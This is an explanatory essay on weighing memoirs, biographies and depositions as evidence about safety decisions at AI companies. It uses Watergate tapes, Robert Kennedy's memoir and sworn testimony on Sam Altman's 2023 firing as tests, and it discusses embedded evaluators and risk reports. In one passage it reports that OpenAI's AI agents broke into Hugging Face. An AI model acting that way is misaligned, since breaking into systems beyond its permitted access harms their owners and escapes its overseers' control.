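# Insider memoirs, biographies and long interviews as sources on decisions inside AI companies

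## The sources, and how their reliability can be judged

Insider accounts are memoirs, biographies and long interviews in which people who worked at a company, or who knew people who did, describe what happened there. They matter for studying AI because a few companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, decide in private whether their models are safe enough to build and sell. Here, a safety decision is a company's choice about whether, when or under what checks to train, test or release a model, or about who has the power to stop it.

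Outsiders can see when a model was released, but not who wanted to wait, which test results the decision-makers had, or whether anyone present could have said no. Companies also choose whom they let in. OpenAI invited the journalist Karen Hao to interview employees at its headquarters and then rescinded the invitation, as Deck recounts in *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025). Much of what the public knows about these decisions therefore comes from people who took part in them, who have fading memories, reputations to protect and, quite often, shares in the company.

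### Who controls the text

A memoir is a participant's own published account, whether a book, an essay or a long post. The author controls the text, within limits. An editor may press for a livelier story, the publisher's lawyers will cut anything that might lead to a libel suit, and a former employee who signed a confidentiality agreement has to leave some things out. A post on a personal website may have been published without anyone else reading it first.

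In a cooperative biography, the subject gives the author interviews or access without necessarily approving the text. The author and publisher decide what to print, but the subject strongly influences which colleagues feel free to talk, which documents the author sees, and whether there will be a second interview. An author who needs that second interview has a reason to soften criticism of the subject.

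A biographer who works without the subject's cooperation avoids that bargain but gets less access. According to Deck, Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former executives and employees for *Empire of AI* (2025), her book on OpenAI, and drew on company memos and messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. The author chooses the material for a book like this, subject to cuts by lawyers. The risk is that the sources are unrepresentative, since people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk than people without one. Long magazine investigations have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses one such investigation, a 16,000-word New Yorker article about OpenAI's chief executive.

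A long interview is a published conversation of an hour or more with an insider, usually on a podcast. The host chooses the questions and what to cut, but the answers are largely in the speaker's own words. Because the recording is also dated, an interview is the easiest of these sources to compare with what the speaker did later. However, the host seldom has internal documents to question the guest about, and a host who wants more chief executives on the show will rarely persist with a hard question.

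### Unnamed sources and remembered speech

Biographers and reporters rely heavily on people who will not give their names. Speaking "on background" usually means that the writer may use what the source says but may identify the source only by a description they have agreed on. Practice varies, so careful writers settle the terms before the conversation starts. A Reuters story, which ran as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, contains a typical case: "a person familiar with the matter" told the agency that Anthropic had become more open in its talks with outside reviewers. That person may work for Anthropic, which would like the public to think so, or for a reviewer, which has less reason to flatter the company. The reporter knows which, but readers cannot tell, nor can they tell whether two authors who each cite "someone close to the board"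 spoke to the same person.

Some of the quoted dialogue in these sources is reconstructed. When the writer was not in the room and nobody recorded the conversation, the writer asks people who were there what each person said and prints the remembered words in quotation marks. People tend to remember the gist of a conversation longer than its wording, but a line recalled after four years looks the same on the page as a line from an e-mail. Only the endnotes, if there are any, show the difference.

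### Five tests

Historians and judges put much the same questions to any witness. Five of them suit insider accounts of AI companies.

1. Was the witness present? A firsthand account comes from someone who saw or heard the event, a secondhand account from someone who heard about it from another person.
2. How long afterwards did the witness give the account? Details fade, and people who know how the story ended tend to remember having seen it coming.
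3. What did the witness stand to gain or lose? Founders have companies to promote, and directors who lost a boardroom fight have the fight to explain; some former employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, contracts under which they promise not to criticise the company, often in return for money or shares. An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more belief than a boast.
4. Do the accounts trace to different witnesses? Five articles that all go back to one talkative director amount to one account. Accounts are independent only if they do not trace back to the same witness or document.
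5. Does a contemporaneous record agree? Such a record dates from the time of the event: an e-mail, a text message, a diary entry, the minutes of a meeting.

The fifth test can override the other four, because an e-mail's wording stays the same, while a story can change as it is retold. But people write e-mails to persuade, and sometimes with a future lawsuit in mind. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, in answer to lawyers' questions. As evidence, it falls somewhere between memory and document. The witness may be speaking years later and have a lot at stake, but deliberate lying is a crime, and the lawyer asking the questions may have the witness's old messages.

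A biography can make a claim without showing how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose a biographer writes of the research chief at an imaginary company, "He feared the model was unsafe." The biographer might have an e-mail that the research chief sent the night before the release, explaining his alarm and asking for two more weeks of testing. Or the research chief might have told the biographer so three years later, after the model had caused a scandal and having been afraid would reflect well on him. The claim could also come from a colleague who remembers him saying it in a meeting, or from a former employee who left before the release and heard the story from that colleague at a party.

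Readers see the same six words in all four cases. The e-mail is strong evidence that he raised the alarm at the time, though he could have had a second motive for wanting a delay. His own late recollection passes the first test but does badly on the next two. The colleague can vouch for what he said, which may differ from what he felt. The former employee's account adds nothing to the colleague's, so a biographer who treated them as two sources would be counting one person twice.

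### What kind of claim the evidence can carry

Even an account that passes every test can show only that something happened, not how common it was. A reliable witness with a supporting e-mail can establish that a company released a model before a review was complete, which is enough to refute an executive who says this never happens. It is not evidence that the company does so often, or more often than its rivals, because insider accounts rarely mention the releases where the review finished on time.

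To establish how often something happens, someone has to be able to see and count all the cases. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that number holds up in court, it will go well beyond anything a memoirist could offer, but readers would still need to know the total number of cases from which the 80 were drawn.

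Insiders are not very good at estimating how much AI speeds up their company's research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined this question at Anthropic in autumn 2026. In informal Slack polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier pace on the company's own index. The polls measured individual employees' speed at work, which is easy to mistake for the whole company's progress when the person talking works there.

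A reader can also judge claims about what a company decided separately from claims about who decided it and why. The decision itself often leaves public evidence, such as a release date or a public delay, so this is where the reader depends least on anyone's word. To learn who decided, the reader needs minutes or an account from someone who was in the room. Formal authority can mislead, since a board may ratify a decision the chief executive has already made. Motive is the hardest to establish, because only the people who decided know their reasons. They may not all have had the same reason, and each has an incentive to remember the most respectable one.

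### Other records of safety decisions

By late 2026 readers had other sources too, including the system cards that AI companies commonly publish with major new models. A system card describes the tests that the company ran and chose to report, with their results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", but OpenAI itself decides what is relevant. A card can also be accurate and still leave out the newest models. In the card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at 1.7 times. METR reached a higher figure because, according to Infobae, it included data on models that Anthropic had not yet released.

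OpenAI wrote its framework for managing severe risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets out the process OpenAI intends to follow, but it doesn't show whether anyone followed that process in a particular case.

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in its risk reports. METR checked one part of the August 2026 report against non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In practice, somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, companies do not make structured, standardised claims about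 risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

Companies also publish incident reports, and in August 2026 outside researchers published their own investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had six days on site and acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, lists choices that OpenAI's staff made, including how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, and how quickly to resume training afterwards. A reader of any incident report should look for such decisions, because its writers can trace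 every step the software took without naming the person who approved the test.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months and then publishes findings. The case for this is that tests on a finished model miss too much. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in that conclusion because it does this work. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, calling it "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

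Anthropic has started to carry out its promise by giving one evaluator the full level of access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. NDTV reports that the company can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

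Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report. METR's study of the research speed-up began before the September promise and ran separately from it. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public must still take METR's word for much of what it found, roughly as readers of a memoir must take the writer's.

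OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak knows such arrangements firsthand because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had fired him, so he may have a grievance. Transluce also concedes the point, even though it hopes to continue working with OpenAI. It writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's, and that it may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

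OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes having credible evaluators inside the company at all but concludes that Altman has not met his commitment.

Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, but if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee who wants the public to know that a manager overruled the safety team may therefore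 still have to write a memoir or talk to a biographer.

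## Watergate and the Cuban missile crisis: insider accounts checked against tapes

An insider's account of a private meeting is hard to check because usually nobody recorded the meeting. The Cuban missile crisis and Watergate are exceptions, because John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon secretly taped conversations in the White House. In each case, a man who had been in the room described the conversations at length before the tapes became public.

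### John Dean's testimony

In June 1972 police arrested five men in the offices of the Democratic National Committee, in Washington's Watergate building. They had planned to tap the telephones on behalf of Nixon's re-election campaign. John Dean, the president's counsel, helped run the cover-up and later turned witness. In June 1973 he gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he had gone through a file of newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he was doing when each story appeared. Some writers were so impressed that they called him "the human tape recorder".

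In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser treated Dean's testimony as if it came from a memory experiment. He compared it with the White House transcripts, which Nixon had published partly in the hope that they would discredit Dean. Neisser could compare only two meetings, because only for those did he have both Dean's account and a transcript that seemed unedited. He checked whether Dean had the words right and, where Dean did not, whether he had the gist.

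The earlier meeting took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. A grand jury had just indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior, and Dean went to the Oval Office expecting praise. He told the senators that Nixon asked him to sit down, said he had done a good job and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he declined the credit and warned that the whole affair might unravel one day.

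Almost none of this matches the transcript. Nixon did not open with such praise, and Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" rather than warning him. Nixon did compliment Dean later in the meeting, on his skill at "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean left that out of his testimony. Dean did remember a real exchange about the bugging of an earlier campaign, but he said Nixon had brought up J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, when Dean had done so himself. Neisser concluded that Dean was describing the meeting as it should have been.

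Cross-examination did not expose Dean's memory errors very well. When Senator Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first admitted that he could not recall one remark and had inferred that Nixon was pleased. Baker kept pressing, and Dean eventually swore that a compliment missing from the transcript was "close to the exact language". Neisser suspects that the questioning made Dean more believable overall. Depositions should be read cautiously too, since a witness who does not remember the exact words may supply them anyway if a lawyer insists.

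Dean's memory was much better for 21 March 1973, when he spent an hour alone with Nixon explaining how dangerous the cover-up had become. He got the gist right, but he had prepared the talk in advance and probably went over it many times afterwards, so he was remembering his own speech. He still embellished it by telling the senators he had warned Nixon that the cancer close to the presidency would kill the president himself. He had told Nixon about the cancer, but not that it would kill him.

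Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, then joined them for another 45 minutes, and Dean remembered almost nothing of the conversation after Haldeman came in. Nixon said repeatedly, both before and after Haldeman arrived, that he could find a million dollars for the men who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered the remark but placed it on 13 March, eight days earlier, though the transcript for that day contains nothing like it. He even described Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he said it.

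Neisser separates three things a witness can get right: the exact words, the gist of a particular conversation, and the general state of affairs. Dean rarely recalled the exact words, and he recalled the gist only where he had rehearsed it or heard it many times. But he was right about the general state of affairs. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and the men Dean named were in it. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for such memories, in which one vivid scene represents repeated events.

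Neisser thinks Dean was mostly not lying, because the real conversation of 15 September was as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described, so Dean had little to gain by inventing another. But nearly all the changes made Dean look better, and Neisser leaves open whether Dean made some of them on purpose.

Dean's case is limited evidence about other witnesses. Neisser guessed that Dean, who was ambitious and knew how much depended on his testimony, reconstructed more than most people would. Neisser also knew before he started that the courts had vindicated Dean, which made it easier to call him right at a deeper level. Readers of a new memoir have no such verdicts. Dean's errors seem to be ordinary, though. *Autobiographical misremembering: John Dean is not alone*, a survey study, found that people asked about public events from the 1930s to the 1980s also rebuilt half-remembered facts around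 a theme. In a review of memory errors, Schacter (1999) says that people regularly attach real memories to the wrong source and let present beliefs colour what they recall.

Dean's confidence did not indicate which of his memories were accurate. Neisser later found errors in flashbulb memories, the vivid recollections people have of hearing shocking news, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*. He and Nicole Harsch questioned students the morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and again more than two years later. Many gave a different account the second time and were sure it was right. But research on police line-ups has found that witnesses who are certain at a first, properly run identification are usually right. Certainty after months of retelling is a much weaker sign of accuracy, and most memoirists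 have been telling their stories for years.

### Robert Kennedy's memoir

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, known as the ExComm, who argued for thirteen days over whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. The group included his brother Robert, the attorney general, whose memoir of the crisis appeared in 1969, the year after he was assassinated. The New York Review of Books called it "a valuable historical document".

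In *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy (1969) presents himself as a voice of restraint. He writes that he supported a blockade because he could not accept a surprise attack that would kill thousands of civilians, and that the group spent more time on this moral question in the first five days than on any other matter.

Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person from outside the ExComm to hear the tapes, in the early 1980s. He had worked on Robert Kennedy's 1968 presidential campaign and expected the recordings to confirm the memoir. Stern reports in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* that he instead heard Robert Kennedy argue for a full invasion on the first day. Kennedy objected that a blockade would mean sinking Russian ships, and he suggested staging an incident as a pretext for war. On 25 October he wanted to revive the bombing option. His last recorded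 words on the subject were "I'd like to take Cuba back. That would be nice." He did raise the moral objection to a surprise attack, but it was not a main theme of the first week.

The book is also wrong about attendance, which is easy to check. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern notes that Kennedy described Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, as frequently absent. Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings and was the only participant who openly challenged Kennedy's hard line.

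Documentary evidence, which would normally reassure a reader, was misleading here. Arthur Schlesinger, a biographer with special access to Robert Kennedy's papers, found a record of Kennedy warning on the first day that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", and took it as proof that he had opposed force from the start. The quotation was accurate, but Kennedy was arguing that air strikes would kill so many people that only an invasion could justify them. Schlesinger could not know this while the tapes were secret.

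The other was a colleague, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, who wrote in the book's introduction that Kennedy had "strongly supported the quarantine", the official name for the blockade. He says he wrote this before he knew the manuscript existed, which would make his account independent. But Kennedy in turn calls McNamara the blockade's strongest advocate, and Stern found McNamara calling for escalation on the final day. Both men had the same reason to remember themselves as moderates, so McNamara's agreement adds little support to Kennedy's account.

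The historian Matthew Hayes disputed this reading in 2019, arguing that Kennedy was pressing his colleagues to consider every option and that Stern had quoted him selectively. Stern quotes Kennedy as saying on the first day that "we should just get into it", but in the fuller passage Kennedy is asking whether that would be the argument. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, Stern replies that he listened again and heard no hedging, and that the proposal to stage an incident followed within minutes. Hayes has a point about that sentence, but devil's advocacy doesn't easily explain the remarks of 25 October or the wish to take Cuba back.

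The tapes leave gaps, however. The recorders were in the White House, and by Kennedy's account the group held some of its arguments about the blockade at the State Department. Stern had to rely on minutes for unrecorded meetings. He can show what Kennedy said in recorded meetings, but has less evidence for denying that Kennedy helped to win people over elsewhere.

### The missile trade

On the evening of 27 October the president sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy writes that he told Dobrynin there could be no "quid pro quo", and mentioned only that the president had long wanted those missiles out and expected them to go soon.

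Dobrynin cabled Moscow the same night. According to his cable, which the National Security Archive reproduces in translation, Robert Kennedy said the president was ready to agree on Turkey too, but would need four or five months and could say nothing about it in public. Three days later, Dobrynin reported that Kennedy had confirmed the "understanding" and again insisted on secrecy (Dobrynin, 1962, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*).

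Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, edited the book after Robert Kennedy's death. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, prodded by Dobrynin, he admitted that the text he worked from was a diary, that it was "very explicit" about the missiles being part of the deal, and that he had removed this because the trade was still secret. The admission is credible because it embarrassed Sorensen and fits the cable.

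Other participants kept the secret without quite lying. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that they had always denied there was a deal, and that "in the narrowest sense what we said was usually true". They also tried to keep the deal out of writing. When Khrushchev sent a letter that mentioned the trade, Robert Kennedy handed it back to Dobrynin. According to Stern's reply to Hayes, Kennedy said that such a document could surface one day and ruin his political career.

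Dean got many details wrong but described the cover-up correctly, so a patient reader could still have learned from him what was going on in the White House. A reader of *Thirteen Days*, however, would have been misled about how the crisis ended, because someone who knew the truth had cut it from the book.

It is harder to say whether Robert Kennedy deliberately portrayed himself as a moderate, but he had a motive, since he ran for the Senate in 1964. After the president's death, an aide, Kenneth O'Donnell, read a draft and remarked, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Kennedy is said to have answered that his brother wasn't running and he was. The story is secondhand, though Stern says the two surviving witnesses confirmed it to him. Stern also raises the possibility that Kennedy drew on the tapes selectively. That would make faulty memory an unlikely explanation,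 but nobody has proved that he did so.

### Which details survive

An insider's description of the general situation is usually the most reliable part of the account. If a former employee writes that managers worried for months about unfinished tests, she is drawing on dozens of conversations, and confusing two of them does little harm. Accounts of prepared remarks also tend to be accurate, at least in outline, as do facts copied from notes. Kennedy's book puts his telephone call to Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m., and so does *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (Kennedy, 1962), which he wrote three days after the call.

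Quoted speech is much less reliable, even when the account includes vivid physical details. So are dates, which matter a great deal when the question is whether someone gave a warning before or after a release. Insiders can also disagree about who was in the room. Kennedy settled the terms of the missile trade with a few advisers in a meeting he did not tape. Rusk's memoir names five people who were there, Sorensen spoke of six, and Bundy counted nine, but all three agree that Rusk suggested what to tell Dobrynin.

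That agreement is unusual, because insiders often dispute who thought of something first. The Americans answered the milder of two letters from Khrushchev and played down the harsher one. History News Network reports that Sorensen credited the president with this idea in 1965, but did not challenge Robert Kennedy's claim to it when editing his memoir. Other participants and scholars have credited at least three more people with it.

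Insider accounts are least reliable about the narrator's own foresight or moral stand. Dean credited himself with a warning he never gave, and Kennedy described a brief moral objection as the centre of a week's debate. Even a dated record of an objection helps only if enough of it survives to show the objection's purpose.

The absence of an event from insider memoirs is weak evidence that it didn't happen. By Bundy's count, nine people knew about the missile trade, and more than 26 years passed before one of them publicly admitted that it had been a deal. Memoirs by several members of one team may all omit the same thing because they agreed to. It helps to find a source from the other side of the negotiation, such as Dobrynin, who reported to his own superiors the night the trade was discussed and had no reason to protect the Kennedys.

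## The firing of Sam Altman: two biographies checked against sworn testimony

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Nearly all the staff, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within a week Altman had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats.

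The directors were supposed to oversee Altman on the nonprofit's behalf. They were not deciding whether to release a model, but a board that cannot remove a chief executive will struggle to stop him from releasing one, and the week settled who had that power. No tape of the directors' discussions has come out, as the White House tapes did, but several of the people involved have since testified under oath. Their testimony allows a partial check on two books that appeared before it became public.

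### Two books, one explanation

*The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* both came out on 20 May 2025. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, had Altman's cooperation, including interviews with him. Hao wrote her book without OpenAI's cooperation. Hagey's publisher counts more than 200 interviews, but that figure covers the whole book, which begins with Altman's childhood. Hao's figure of more than 90 includes only current and former OpenAI people. The two figures therefore can't be used to judge which author had better sources on the firing.

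Transformer's *Book Review* compared the two accounts the day before publication. In Hagey's account, the move against Altman began with Murati and Sutskever, although most people had assumed it began with the independent directors. Murati complained in detail about Altman's "toxic" management style. According to Hagey, Murati told Toner that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, would undermine them or destroy their credibility. Sutskever thought Altman was dishonest and was "terrified of what would happen" if Altman learned of the talks with the board. The directors considered these complaints alongside times they believed Altman had lied to them, and decided he could not stay.

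Hao gives much the same explanation in harsher terms. She writes that Altman, sometimes with Brockman, had habitually manipulated and lied to people, and that several senior executives described his behaviour as abuse. In her account, Altman was gradually trying to "cloud their visibility" so that the directors could never hold him in check.

Altman's cooperation with Hagey doesn't seem to have made her account of the firing kinder to him. She even looked for earlier signs of the same conduct. At Loopt, the location-sharing start-up Altman ran in his twenties, she found that senior managers had complained to the board that he "sometimes said things that weren't true", and that a dozen of them later asked for a new chief executive. Transformer's reviewer, however, thought she was sometimes too quick to let Altman have the last word. He praised Hao's reporting but thought her polemics detracted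 from it.

The reviewer also wrote that the books "finally put the matter to rest". That was premature, because most of the people in the story had not yet testified about it.

### Toner's interview and the new board's reply

Toner had already given her version in public. In May 2024 she told the podcast The TED AI Show that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's fund for investing in startups, and had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she published a research paper that annoyed him, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

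Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the events and found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. He added that nearly all employees had asked for Altman's return.

Taylor and Toner were mostly answering different questions, although his reply sounds like a rebuttal. Toner said that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them, including what he told them about safety. According to OpenAI's own summary of the review, published in March 2024, a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board led to his firing, but his conduct did not require it. Those findings are compatible with Toner's claims about ChatGPT and the fund. Taylor did contradict the popular theory that the directors had seen a frightening new model and panicked, but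 Toner hadn't made that claim.

OpenAI has never published the full findings. Shivon Zilis, who left the board months before the firing, testified in 2026 that this troubled her "more than anything else" about the episode because, in her view, the firm never told the public what had really happened.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The sworn testimony comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which was not about the firing. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, accused them of betraying the charity's mission and enriching themselves. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk, who owned a rival company, xAI, was angry because he could not control OpenAI.

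Lawyers took depositions in 2025, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The firing had little to do with Musk's donations, but his lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), they used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Musk's side had a strong incentive to bring out complaints about Altman, as OpenAI's side did to make the old board look incompetent. Several witnesses apparently thought that the complaints were true and that the board was incompetent, but neither side had much reason to bring out both views.

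On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court did not rule on the merits or make any finding on whether Altman had deceived his board. Readers therefore cannot check the OpenAI testimony against verdicts like those that vindicated John Dean.

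### Sutskever's deposition

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. The public transcript is an excerpt that at one point jumps from page 169 to page 300. Much of it concerns a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley before the firing. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever told Molo that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

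He sent the memo as a disappearing e-mail because he worried that it would leak. He said he didn't send it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear".

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then read Sutskever sentences from an article that Hagey had adapted from her book for The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey for the article. She had written that he had been waiting for a moment when "the board dynamics" would allow the directors to replace Altman. He confirmed this, saying he had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam" and that a series of departures from the board had produced one. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible for most of that time.

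Hagey also wrote that the staff's reaction astounded Sutskever because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever denied this and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

Both of her sentences describe what Sutskever was thinking. Since she had not spoken to him, she must have relied on what he told other people or on what they supposed he thought. She was right that he had waited a long time for a friendlier board, which is impressive. Her other sentence resembles John Dean's mistakes, because it is plausible that Sutskever misjudged the staff, but the detail that makes it a better story is wrong. His correction is not certain either, since he was speaking almost two years later and few people would enjoy admitting that they had expected applause.

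The memo was written at the time, so it is a reliable record of what Sutskever told the directors, but much of its evidence about what Altman did is secondhand. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had written that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors" (YC is Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran before OpenAI). He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for a dispute over the safety review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo, and for a damaging story about how Brockman had left an earlier job, which Sutskever didn't check with Brockman.

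In the memo, Sutskever named colleagues who had witnessed various episodes and suggested that the directors talk to some of them. He had not talked to them himself ("It didn't occur to me," he said), and he did not know whether any director had. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". This admission is one of the more believable statements in the transcript because it makes him look careless.

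Sutskever wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman. His lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side, and the deposition ended with the lawyers arguing about whether anyone had asked for it.

### What the other witnesses said

Most people know the trial testimony through reporters. The Verge ran a live blog from the courtroom, in which Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) covered Zilis, Murati and the start of Toner's recorded deposition. Field and Lopatto (2026) covered the rest of Toner's evidence and McCauley's, and Lopatto and Field (2026) covered Altman's day on the stand. Notes typed during testimony capture striking phrases well but can lose the context. In one note, Toner attributes the firing to a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act. Another note, apparently on the same deposition, gives Altman's lack of candour about the startup fund as the primary reason.

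News reports also disagreed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this about Musk. The Bloomberg version is almost certainly a slip, since Musk had left OpenAI's board before Murati joined the company. RTÉ reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. In his deposition, Sutskever said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for that long, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

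With that caution, the testimony can be set beside the two books.

| Claim in the book | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey: Sutskever waited for the board's make-up to change | Sutskever said this was correct | Confirmed |
| Hagey: he expected the staff to cheer | He said he expected no strong feelings | Wrong, by his account |
| Hagey: he was terrified that Altman would find out | He hid the memo from Altman and sent it by disappearing e-mail | Secrecy confirmed; terror untested |
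| Hagey: Murati and Sutskever began the move against Altman | Toner said Sutskever approached her; Murati supplied material but later wanted Altman back | Confirmed for Sutskever, unclear for Murati |
| Hagey: Murati told Toner that Altman manipulated and undermined people | Murati testified that he deceived and undermined her | Gist supported; wording unchecked |
| Hao: several senior executives could not trust what Altman said | Murati and Sutskever both testified that he was dishonest | Supported by two executives |
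| Hao: Altman tried to stop the board from checking him | Toner and Zilis described the board's ignorance of ChatGPT's release; Altman denied trying to deceive it | Lapse supported; intent disputed |

The complaint about ChatGPT's release is the best supported of the specific complaints. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated" to help it do its job. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis has children with Musk, whose lawyers represented her, so she was hardly neutral, but she knew firsthand what the board had known. The two agree about the lapse, though Toner's weary account conveys little of the alarm that Zilis remembered.

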